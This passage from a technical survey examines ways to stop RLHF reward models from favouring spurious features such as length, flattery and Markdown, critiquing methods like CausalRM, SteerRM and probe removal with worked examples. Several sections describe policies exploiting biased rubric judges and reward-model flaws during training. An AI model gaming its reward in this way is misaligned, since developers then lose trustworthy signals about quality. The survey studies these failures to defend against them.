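Wang and colleagues tested both versions on four biases, training policies from Llama-3 8B by reinforcement learning. For sycophancy, they used prompts containing a question and the user's own tentative answer, and put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. The conditional penalty is the right one here because the preference label determined how often the phrase appeared. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. This fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

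That measure exaggerates the change. If the rate were the same for every prompt, a policy that used the phrase in 96.8% of its responses would score about 20%. The user's answer was also always correct, so the experiment does not test whether the policy would contradict a user who is wrong.

The length experiment compared 60 policies trained with the conditional penalty to 56 trained with an ordinary reward model, most of the latter with a simple deduction for length. The conditional penalty gave higher win rates at comparable lengths. Larger values of $\lambda$ also moved shorter responses up the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues read this as a reduction in length bias, but a large enough $\lambda$ could overcorrect and make the model favour short answers. If the model were neutral to length, the average length should be the same at every rank, at least among answers of equal quality.

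The concept bias experiment used reviews in which every positive example mentioned one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and the policy had to label reviews as positive or negative. The table averages the results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of a score that is zero when the concept has no effect.

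| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 98.6%, 0.6 | 97.7%, 3.8 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 57.6%, 6.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 82.4%, 1.8 | 65.3%, 2.3 |

The conditional model was over-penalised on IMDB. Its bias fell by two-thirds, but its accuracy dropped to 57.6%, and even a classifier that guesses at random has no bias. A developer who looked only at the bias score would have picked the conditional model for all three datasets. The penalty weights were 0.1 for Yelp and Amazon and 0.3 for IMDB, so a weight that works on one dataset gives little guidance for the next.

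The concept is part of the prompt in this experiment, which helps explain why the conditional penalty removed more bias. A reward model might prefer "positive" whenever a review mentions food and "negative" otherwise. In every pair, one label then gets the high score and the other gets the low one, whether or not the review mentions food, so the overall distributions match and an unconditional penalty on scores is zero. Among the correct labels, the distributions differ because the correct label for a negative review that mentions food gets a low score. The unconditional penalty still reduced the bias, possibly because it acted on the internal representation.

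To test for discrimination, Wang and colleagues filtered HH-RLHF down to 35,567 examples with demographic words and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. They then asked the policies for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a transplant. When only a name suggested race and gender, the average effect of the demographic attributes was 0.224 with the ordinary reward model, 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. Although the average fell under the conditional penalty, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264. General quality, as judged by a GPT-4 model, hardly changed.

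### PRISM and several features at once

A developer usually suspects more than one feature. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) propose PRISM (unrelated to the preference dataset of that name), a method for handling several together. Their theory treats changes such as making a response longer or warmer in tone as a group of transformations, so one can combine any two changes and undo any of them. They start from a kernel that measures how similar two responses are and average it over all transformed versions of both. The average is the same whichever versions one starts from, so it is a group-invariant kernel.

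The training loss uses something simpler. For each suspect feature $j$, let $\Phi_j$ be its measured value. The loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$-\log\sigma(m - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-(\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l))^2/\omega_j^2},$$

where the $\alpha_j$ are weights that sum to 1, the $\omega_j$ set the scale for each feature, and the correlations run over a whole training batch. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses are alike in the suspect features and close to 0 when they differ. It changes whenever an edit changes a response's length, so it lacks the invariance that the theory establishes for the averaged kernel.

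$K$ slightly raises the margin required for pairs that the suspect features can't explain. The first term has the form of Rao and Kupper's win probability, with $\lambda_1 K$ as the threshold. The idea is sensible, but its effect is small. Ye and colleagues never raise $\lambda_1$ above 0.1. At that value, the gradient pushing the scores apart is 0.52 instead of 0.50 for a pair with a margin of zero, and the increase is at most about 11% at any margin.

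The correlation term acts on the bias directly, but because it pools all the prompts in a batch, a model can satisfy it without changing any comparison. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 0 and 1. The longer answer scores one point higher in both cases, yet the correlation between length and score over the four answers is zero. The model has lowered all its scores on the prompt with long answers, which doesn't affect the preference loss. Centring the scores and the features within each prompt before computing the correlation would prevent this.

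The results suggest that the loophole matters. Ye and colleagues report that their PRISM model's scores on *RM-Bench* were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. Yet the model chose the correct response 90.6% of the time when that response had the more elaborate style and 46.9% when it had the plainer one. The ordinary Skywork model that did best in the benchmark's original tests had almost the same gap. PRISM did score higher on RewardBench than a Bradley-Terry model of the same size (87.8% against 84.7%), mostly because it was more accurate on reasoning (93.1% against 86.4%).

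PRISM needs a list of features and a way to measure each one. Ye and colleagues count characters and distinct words, and ask GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. They raised both weights from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training and then lowered them to 0.06, but did not tune them. Their features also include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, which most developers would put in the base. With a larger $\lambda_2$, the penalty would push the reward to ignore helpfulness, and a low correlation with every listed feature would then be a sign of failure.

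### A penalty from a prompt decoder

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid listing spurious features. They assume that a response combines the intention behind the prompt with artifacts unrelated to the prompt. A faithful response should therefore reveal the prompt, while padding and flattery should not help anyone guess it.

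They train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. The decoder is linear and takes as input the 192 most active features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the response. Its training data contain 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models, so that quirks of individual responses tend to average out. The squared error of the prediction is the signal, and a lower error means that the response fits the prompt better. Writing $s$ for this error, $c$ for the preferred response and $r$ in the subscript for the rejected one, the reward model's loss becomes

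$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

If the preferred response has the lower decoder error, the added term is negative and the pair pushes the two rewards apart more strongly, while a lower error on the rejected response weakens the push. Lu and colleagues show that the loss is the ordinary preference loss for $f = r + ks$, where $s$ is the decoder error. The best $f$ is therefore the ordinary reward, and the best $r$ is the ordinary reward minus $ks$.

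They also prove that, with enough data, the decoder comes close to an ideal one that ignores artifacts. The proof assumes that intention and artifacts add up in the response's representation and that artifacts are independent of the prompt. For a single new response, however, their error bound includes a term that is proportional to the size of the artifacts and doesn't shrink with more training data.

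In a test on 300 responses, the decoder error was lower for the original than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was lower for the response people preferred than for the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal complements human labels, but it also means that a reward relying mainly on the signal would be no better than guessing at which response people prefer.

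The settings make this a real concern. For the larger of two reward models, $k$ was 64,000, so a difference in decoder error of 0.001 changes the margin by 64, while ordinary margins are usually a few points. A pair whose label disagrees with the decoder by that much has almost no gradient, and a pair that agrees has a full-strength gradient however large its margin already is. On these figures, the method works more like a filter that discards labels the decoder contradicts than like a gentle correction. The model also can't have got close to the minimum, where the decoder error would outweigh the ordinary reward and accuracy would fall towards chance. Applying the penalty only after the first of two passes through the data may have kept the model from getting that close.

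The penalty raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% for the larger model and from 72.5% to 74.5% for the smaller one, where RRM did better with 75.5%. In a test of helpful answers, the ordinary model scored the lengthened version above the shortened one only 24.6% of the time, so it was biased against length. The penalty brought this to 48.0%, which means neither version was consistently favoured, although the score differences within individual pairs could still be large. The penalised model also scored on-topic answers above ones that drifted off topic in 64.2% of comparisons, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

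Lu and colleagues compared values of $k$ on RewardBench, the same benchmark they used to report the improvement, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The best value for the larger model was the largest they tried.

Too strong a penalty hurts accuracy on safety first. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" reveals almost nothing about the prompt, so it has a high decoder error and is penalised. The method therefore switches the penalty off for pairs in which the preferred response has a much higher error than the other. When Lu and colleagues set the cut-off so high that the penalty would rarely be switched off, the smaller model's accuracy on safety fell to 65.7%, from 83.2% without any penalty. With the best cut-off it was 79.1%. They also acknowledge that the decoder error doesn't penalise a response that is on topic but false. The developer doesn't have to list spurious features,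 but does have to know where a good response should depart from what the prompt asks for.

### Penalising differences between paraphrases

Language models can now supply many of the counterfactual versions that Wang and colleagues thought too hard to create. Wu and colleagues, who found that rewording lowers the accuracy of reward models, also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. If $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$, a squared penalty of this kind is

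$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

Averaged over responses, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the mean squared margin that a tester would compute on matched pairs. It therefore penalises violations themselves, including those of the reward model that treats length in opposite ways on coding and cooking questions, if the paraphrases vary in length. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on paraphrases also made the model more robust to other kinds of rewrite and roughly halved its loss of accuracy on harder conversations. Policies they aligned with the more robust model won up to 59% of comparisons with policies aligned with an ordinary one.

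For small margins, the squared penalty has nearly the same effect as a tie. With $\alpha = 1/8$, both push a margin of 0.2 towards zero with a gradient of about 0.05. At a margin of 6, the tie's gradient has levelled off at about 0.5, while the squared penalty's has grown to 1.5. The larger gradient is useful if the margin is a violation. But if the paraphrase lost a "not" and deserves its low score, the squared penalty pushes three times as hard towards the wrong score, so the developer should check the paraphrases with the largest margins or cap the penalty. The developer doesn't have to name a spurious feature, but must trust the paraphraser to preserve everything in the base.

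A large $\alpha$ can also make the reward model shrink all its scores. Halving every score cuts the squared penalty to a quarter, but the violations stay just as large relative to the score differences that reflect quality. To choose $\alpha$, a developer can train with several values and, for each, divide the typical violation on held-out paraphrases by the average quality margin. Once that ratio stops falling, a larger $\alpha$ only shrinks the scores. The MMD penalty with a fixed kernel can also be reduced by shrinking all scores together, but a correlation is unaffected.

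Researchers have also used invariance penalties in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, note that experts have their own habits, and that pooling their demonstrations can lead the learned reward to favour a habit as if it were part of the task. Their penalty favours rewards whose features predict expert behaviour in the same way for every expert, and they report better policies when the environment's dynamics change. This approach requires a record of who gave each demonstration. A developer could apply the same idea to groups of annotators, but the learned reward would still treat length as part of the task if every group preferred long answers.

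## Restricting or correcting the model itself

A reward model penalized for using a spurious feature still has access to that feature and may use it. Developers can instead change the model itself, either by controlling which information can affect the score or by editing the model after training.

### Computing the reward from named features

The strictest approach is to compute the reward from nothing but scores on a list of features, as *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) proposes. The developer lists features such as readability and correctness. A prompted language model gives each response a score $\phi_c(x,y)$ on every feature $c$, and a logistic regression fits the weights to human preferences:

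$$r(x,y) = \sum_c w_c\,\phi_c(x,y).$$

This reward satisfies the principle by construction, because two responses with the same feature scores get the same reward, however much they differ in other ways. But the reward depends on the scores rather than the features themselves, and the language model that produces the scores can be biased too. Suppose two proofs are equally complete, but the scorer gives the longer one 8 for completeness and the shorter one 7. If completeness has a weight of 0.8, the longer proof's reward is 0.8 higher, so the predicted preference for it is 0.69 instead of the 0.50 the principle requires.

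If two responses match in every true feature, the difference between their rewards is a weighted sum of the scorers' errors. If there are five features, each with a weight of 0.4, and polishing the prose raises every score by 0.5, the reward rises by 1.0. If the five errors were instead independent and typically 0.5 in size, their weighted sum would typically be only about 0.45. A single language model that scores every feature is likely to have the same bias on all of them, so its errors will tend to add up.

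Fitting the weights to human labels can also reintroduce a feature that the developer left off the list. For example, annotators might choose according to $q + 0.5\ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length. Two scorers are meant to measure quality, but one outputs $q$ and the other outputs $q + \ell$. A weight of 0.5 on each reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, including their preference for length, and neither weight looks suspicious. To prevent this, the developer can test each scorer on matched pairs before fitting the weights, or set the weights by hand.

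The developer also has to write the list of features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) automates this step by searching for natural-language features that help reconstruct the texts in a dataset. Its features performed about as well as the hand-written ones when the lists were the same length, and a longer automatic list did better. However, a feature such as "uses bullet points" can help reconstruct a text whether or not it should affect the reward, so someone still has to read the list and remove the features that shouldn't.

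### How far rubrics move the problem

Many recent systems replace fixed features with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language-model judge checks one by one. The reward is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted by importance. This provides a reward for open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, whose answers no program can check.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge used in training with stronger reference judges on medical and science tasks. The training judge often credited a compound criterion when the response met only part of it. It also treated implied content as explicit and accepted material only loosely on topic. Stronger judges made fewer of these mistakes, but policies could still exploit them.

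The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives error rates for one weak judge, measured against a panel of frontier models. The judge had a false positive rate of 19.8% and a false negative rate of 4.4% on science rubrics, and rates of 10.3% and 6.8% on medical rubrics. Eighteen judges had balanced accuracies ranging from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, compared with 50% for guessing.

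An error rate alone doesn't show how badly a judge violates the principle. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 20% of unmet criteria on average. If that rate is the same for every kind of response, the errors add noise but favour no style. But the rate could be 30% for vague responses and 10% for precise ones. If a vague and a precise response each miss five criteria, the vague one would score one criterion higher on average. Testers should therefore report false positives separately for each style they suspect.

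Experiments with deliberately biased judges show that these flaws matter in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for such experiments. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies learned to exploit six of eight injected biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less entangled with the task took longer to exploit.

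Better judges don't help with criteria missing from the rubric. According to the same review, a strong judge using the rubric favoured the trained model, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4% of prompts. The reward could depend only on the listed criteria, as intended, but the list omitted things that mattered.

Named criteria can still be worth using despite their errors. The review cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. Splitting the reward into criteria also lets a developer find and rewrite the one that is failing, which is impossible with a single opaque score.

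### Separate heads and bottlenecks

A developer who can't list the relevant features can try to separate the information inside an ordinary reward model. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this for length by training two heads on the same network. One head learns to correlate with length, and the other to predict preferences without correlating with length. The developer discards the length head and uses the other as the reward. If longer answers in the data are better on average, the remaining head loses some real information about quality, as also happens with the unconditional MMD penalty.

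InfoRM, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't require the spurious feature to be identified in advance. It passes the network's representation through an information bottleneck, which penalizes the information kept, so the model should keep only what helps to predict preferences. This removes features that are irrelevant to the labels. But a spurious feature does predict the labels, so training encourages the model to keep it unless the base features already supply the same information.

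A bottleneck can also discard useful information. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems using an InfoRM reward. The policy often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format, and its accuracy fell from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 48.0% after it. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, although they used InfoRM's recommended settings.

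### CausalRM

That competing method, CausalRM, keeps the bottleneck and adds a separate list of numbers for information that should not affect the reward. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$. Linear maps produce two shorter lists from $h$, a causal part $z^c$ with 128 entries and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ with 512. During training, each entry is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on $h$. The reward is a linear function of $z^c$ alone.

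With the weights that Yang and colleagues chose, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,L^{c}_{\text{KL}} + 0.001\,L^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{rec}} - 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms act as bottlenecks because they grow as the distributions of $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ move away from a standard normal distribution. The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding $h$ from both parts together, so information removed from one part must move to the other or this error increases.

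The last term comes from an adversary, a second linear head trained to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, so the rest of the network learns to make those predictions fail. This should leave nothing in $z^{nc}$ that helps predict preferences.

The structure guarantees that the reward can't use $z^{nc}$, but not that length is encoded there. When length predicts the labels, the losses favor encoding it in $z^c$ instead. Suppose length picks out the preferred response in 65% of pairs and the model has no other information about them. Using length in $z^c$ then lowers the preference loss by up to 0.046, while storing a fairly accurate measure of length in one entry adds only about 0.002 to the weighted bottleneck penalty. The adversarial loss also favors moving length out of $z^{nc}$,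 because the adversary could use it there to predict preferences.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a learned representation recovers the relevant factors and ignores the spurious ones. They assume that the representation has the same distribution across several environments, for example one with mostly long answers and one with mostly short ones. If the representation depended on length, its distribution would differ between these environments, so it can't depend on length. But the training loss doesn't use environments or enforce this assumption. They also assume that labels depend only on the relevant factors, which rules out judges who are swayed by length.

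### CausalRM's results

The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. To measure length bias, the team sorted the preferred solutions to maths problems by length, averaged the rewards in each length group, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. To test for phrasing bias, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. The table also includes ODIN and the MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues, both of which require the spurious feature to be specified.

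| Method | Spread of average reward across lengths | Accuracy on unfamiliar maths sets | Accuracy with added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 0.14 | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| MMD penalty | 0.09 | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 85.6% | 70.6% |

An ordinary reward model reached 59.2% accuracy with the added phrase, 11.4 points below an ordinary model trained and tested without it. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. If the test added the phrase to each response independently, exactly one response had it in 42% of pairs. A model that relied only on the phrase in those pairs but judged the others normally would have lost about 9 points. The ordinary model lost more, so relying on the phrase probably also kept it from learning to judge the other pairs well.

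The length result is weaker evidence because it uses averages over many problems, so opposite biases on different problems could cancel out, as in the earlier example with coding and cooking questions. Another test makes it unlikely that the low spread came from the model shrinking all its scores. The team replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left the working unchanged. CausalRM's score fell by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary model, and it fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0%. When the team put the correct answer into a wrong solution, the score rose in 86.6% of cases. This rise can't be a reward for consistency, since the working no longer matched the answer.

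The phrase result is harder to reconcile with the losses. In training pairs where only one response had the phrase, that response was preferred 94% of the time. The losses encourage the model to use such a strong signal, yet it mostly didn't. Removing the bottleneck on $z^{nc}$ lowered accuracy with the added phrase from 70.6% to 63.9%, while removing the bottleneck on $z^c$ lowered it only to 70.1%. The reward head never reads $z^{nc}$, so that bottleneck can affect the reward only through the rest of the network, which trains jointly with it. CausalRM may therefore work more by regularising the whole language model than by separating features correctly. A developer can check the separation by trying to predict the phrase from $z^c$. If this succeeds, the separation has failed, and the bias might return with a new dataset.

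### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training, without changing the language model inside it. To find a direction for length, they take the network's final hidden state $h$ for long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions. They average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. They call this vector $p$ a probe. The correction removes the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

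$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, length and content, and the reward gives each a weight of 0.5. A response that is 2 standard deviations longer than average has the state $(2, 4)$ and scores $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.0$. If the probe points along length, $p = (1, 0)$, the new state is $(0, 4)$ and the score falls to $3.0 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2.0$. A response with the same content that is 1 standard deviation shorter than average has the state $(-1, 4)$. Its score rises from 1.5 to 2.0, the same as the longer response's new score.

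When $\alpha = 1$ and the reward head is linear with weights $w$, the same correction replaces $w$ with $w - (w^{\top}p)\,p$. In the example, the weights change from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0.5)$. The developer can make this change once and then score responses with no extra computation.

The result depends on the probe's accuracy. If long answers in the probe data also had slightly better content, the probe might be $(0.96, 0.28)$. The new weights would then be about $(-0.10, 0.33)$. This small error in the probe's direction reduces the content weight by a third and reverses the bias towards length, so the long response scores 1.12 while the equally good short one scores 1.40.

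The next table covers the five reward models from the earlier tests. The length gap, measured on maths questions, is accuracy with a lengthened correct answer minus accuracy with the original. The hedging penalty is how much accuracy falls when the correct answer sounds unsure, averaged over four datasets that cover maths, reasoning and general knowledge. All figures are in percentage points, and zero is ideal if length and hedging are outside the base.

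| Reward model | Length gap, before and after | Hedging penalty, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34.2, 0.8 | 9.4, −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0, −6.4 | 22.6, 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5, −5.5 | 27.1, 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9, −3.1 | 23.1, 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8, −3.0 | 30.6, −1.5 |

Both corrections worked well on most models, although the length probe barely helped Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the directions for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

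Removing a direction can greatly change the scale of a reward model's scores even when its accuracy changes little. In one model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2. Under reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$, these quality differences would have about a quarter of their former effect on the logarithm of a response's probability. A developer should therefore rescale the scores or choose a new $\beta$ after removing a direction.

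Some directions carry useful information as well as bias. In one test, the team added a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct response and recorded which rating the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that rating correlated with whether the model could answer the question. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they removed the confidence directions completely. For AllenAI's model, removing half of each component raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10. The best amount to remove varies between models, so the developer needs labelled data to choose it.

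This method works poorly for correcting a model's tendency to agree with the user. On mixed reasoning questions, removing an agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut how often it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut how often the model switched from a wrong answer to the user's right one, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths, AllenAI's model switched to wrong answers more often and to right answers less often after the removal.

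To see why, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.50 for guessing. For long versus short answers, this chance was between 0.84 and 1.00, and it fell to between 0.51 and 0.77 after they removed one direction. For agreement with wrong versus right suggestions, it was only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal. A linear classifier has trouble distinguishing the two kinds of agreement, so removing one tends to remove the other.

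### Suppressing features inside the network

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also edits a finished reward model, but uses a sparse autoencoder to find what to remove. The autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a few active features and rebuilds the state from them. Sparse autoencoders already exist for some popular language models, so the team didn't have to train one.

SteerRM looks for features that respond to Markdown by comparing responses with and without it. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 responses with Markdown formatting and then removed only the formatting. For each feature, SteerRM divides the average difference in activation between the two versions by the variability of that difference across pairs, then keeps the ten features with the highest ratios. One of them responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these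 ten features to zero, rebuilds the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer.

The table gives average accuracy for six reward models on *RM-Bench*. In the benchmark's Hard comparisons, the correct response has the plainer style. The last row shows a simpler method the team tried, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states from every response.

| Method | Easy | Matched styles | Hard |
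|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM reduces the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to about 30. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in length and detail, which SteerRM's features were not chosen to capture.

The comparison in the last row doesn't establish the team's conclusion that effective correction requires a sparse autoencoder. Subtracting a fixed vector shifts plain and formatted responses equally. In the two-number example, subtracting $(1, 0)$ from both states lowers both scores by 0.5 and leaves the gap between them at 1.5. Inside a network, later layers make the effect of this shift less predictable, which may explain the collapse. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only as much of the direction as each response contains, and it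 hardly changed overall accuracy.

Rebuilding the hidden state in one of the first ten layers also changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, even with no features suppressed. To isolate the effect of suppressing features, a developer should compare SteerRM with a version that rebuilds the states but removes nothing. The errors were much larger in later layers, probably because training the reward model had changed those layers most, so the team used only the first ten. Formatting is easy to detect there, but a more abstract feature, such as flattery, may form only in later layers that a borrowed autoencoder can't rebuild.

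Features found in one reward model can reduce the accuracy of another. When Sun and colleagues applied features from a Skywork model to Tulu, a reward model built on the same base, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% with matched styles. The edit reversed the bias and also made Tulu worse at judging content. Features chosen on Tulu itself raised accuracy on Hard only to 44.2% but left accuracy with matched styles almost unchanged.

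### Subtracting a length curve

The simplest correction doesn't need access to the network. Huang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), estimate how the average reward changes with length and subtract that curve from every score:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\big(\ell(y)\big),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the response and $g$ is the fitted curve. If the reward rises by 0.5 per standard deviation of length, a response that scores 3.0 and is 2 standard deviations long again drops to 2.0. The curve can bend, so it can also correct a reward that rises up to 300 words and then levels off.

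However, the fitted curve reflects every reason longer responses score higher, including good ones. In the earlier example of three short answers to a factual question and three long answers to a request for a proof, length and score are uncorrelated within each prompt, but a straight line through all six scores still rises by about 0.01 per word. The correction therefore penalizes length, and the 10-word answer now scores 0.2 higher than the 30-word one, although they scored the same before. Fein and colleagues found that, under best-of-N selection, this correction left most models more dependent on length than probe removal did.

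A developer with several responses to each prompt can avoid this problem by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting. In the example, the fitted line is then flat, so the correction changes nothing. If the longer answers to a prompt are also more complete, the developer still needs pairs of responses edited to differ only in length.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | What the developer must know | How it fails |
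|---|---|---|---|
| Named features or a rubric | Language-model calls for every response | Which features should count | The scorers have biases, or the list is too short |
| CausalRM | Retraining, which took about 5% longer than ordinary training on maths | Nothing about the spurious feature | A feature that predicts the labels can stay in the causal part |
| Removing a direction | A few hundred examples and access to the hidden states | The spurious feature, with examples that isolate it | It also removes useful information in the same direction |
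| SteerRM | Matched pairs, a suitable autoencoder, and extra computation for every token | The spurious feature, with examples that isolate it | It weakens the judgement of content, or misses features in later layers |
| Length curve | Scored responses only | That length is the problem | It also subtracts quality that varies with length |

Named features require much more compute when a system scores many responses. With 20 features and a separate call for each, best-of-64 requires 1,280 calls per prompt, whereas removing a direction from a linear head adds no calls. Named features make more sense when the developer can say what a good answer contains but can't predict which shortcuts a model will learn. If the developer already knows the spurious feature and the reward model is otherwise good, editing the finished model takes less compute and is easier to undo.

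For a few features, the developer can skip all these methods and remove the feature from the text before scoring it. If a program strips Markdown from every response, two responses that differ only in markup become the same input and get the same score. This enforces the principle exactly for markup, which SteerRM did not do. It works only where the markup carries no meaning, so code and tables would need separate treatment. Length can't be removed this way, because a program can't shorten a proof without deciding which steps to leave out.

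## Checking that the constraint survives optimisation

A correction can bring a reward model's dependence on a spurious feature close to zero and still leave enough for a policy to exploit. Let $s$ be the length of a response, measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that $s$ follows a normal distribution under the reference policy, is independent of everything else in the reward, and keeps a leftover weight $w$. The exact solution under a KL penalty multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{ws/\beta}$, so the new density of $s$ is proportional to

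$$e^{-s^2/2}\,e^{ws/\beta} = e^{w^2/(2\beta^2)}\,e^{-(s-w/\beta)^2/2}.$$

This is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of $w/\beta$. With $w = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the average length rises by 5 standard deviations. If the reference policy's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the optimised policy's responses average 450 words. The reference policy would exceed that length about once in 3.5 million responses.

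Real training stops well short of this optimum. If quality has a weight of 1, the same formula raises it by 50 standard deviations, and no responses are that good. But the spurious feature may keep growing after quality has levelled off, because an answer that is already correct can always become longer.

Best-of-N applies less optimisation pressure. Even if the score measured only length, the best of 64 responses would be about 2.3 standard deviations longer than average. If the score instead gave quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.1, and the two were independent, the best response would be about 0.23 standard deviations longer than average.

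### Averaging several reward models

An older remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles with reinforcement learning and best-of-N. They found that optimising a policy against one reward model did not improve the policy's score on another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem. Those whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and both worked better than single models. But some exploitation remained because all the members made similar errors.

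Ensembles help with errors from small samples and random seeds, but they do little about a bias in the labels. Suppose each of five reward models gives length a weight of 0.1 that it learned from the shared preference labels, plus an error of its own that is typically also 0.1. In the average of the five, the separate errors typically contribute only 0.045, but the shared 0.1 remains. The shared weight is enough, by the formula for the shift, to produce the shift of 5 standard deviations.

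Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need or made them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several versions. One puts many scoring heads on a shared network, but in one comparison separate small adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate heads. Another method averages the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions, which made the scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. None of these variants removes an error that every member has learned.

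### What a correction changes

Removing the spurious weight directly seems safer. Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens to the policy when a developer does this for one feature at a time. They start from the audit distribution, the fixed collection of prompts and responses on which the developer measures the reward model. If $\Phi$ is the list of measured features, the reward's linear reliance on them is

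$$g = \mathrm{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathrm{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

which are the coefficients of a regression of the reward on the features. The standard correction subtracts one term, $r_{\text{new}} = r - g_i\phi_i$. Repeating the regression on the same data then gives exactly zero for feature $i$ and the old coefficients for all the others, so the correction passes its own test by construction.

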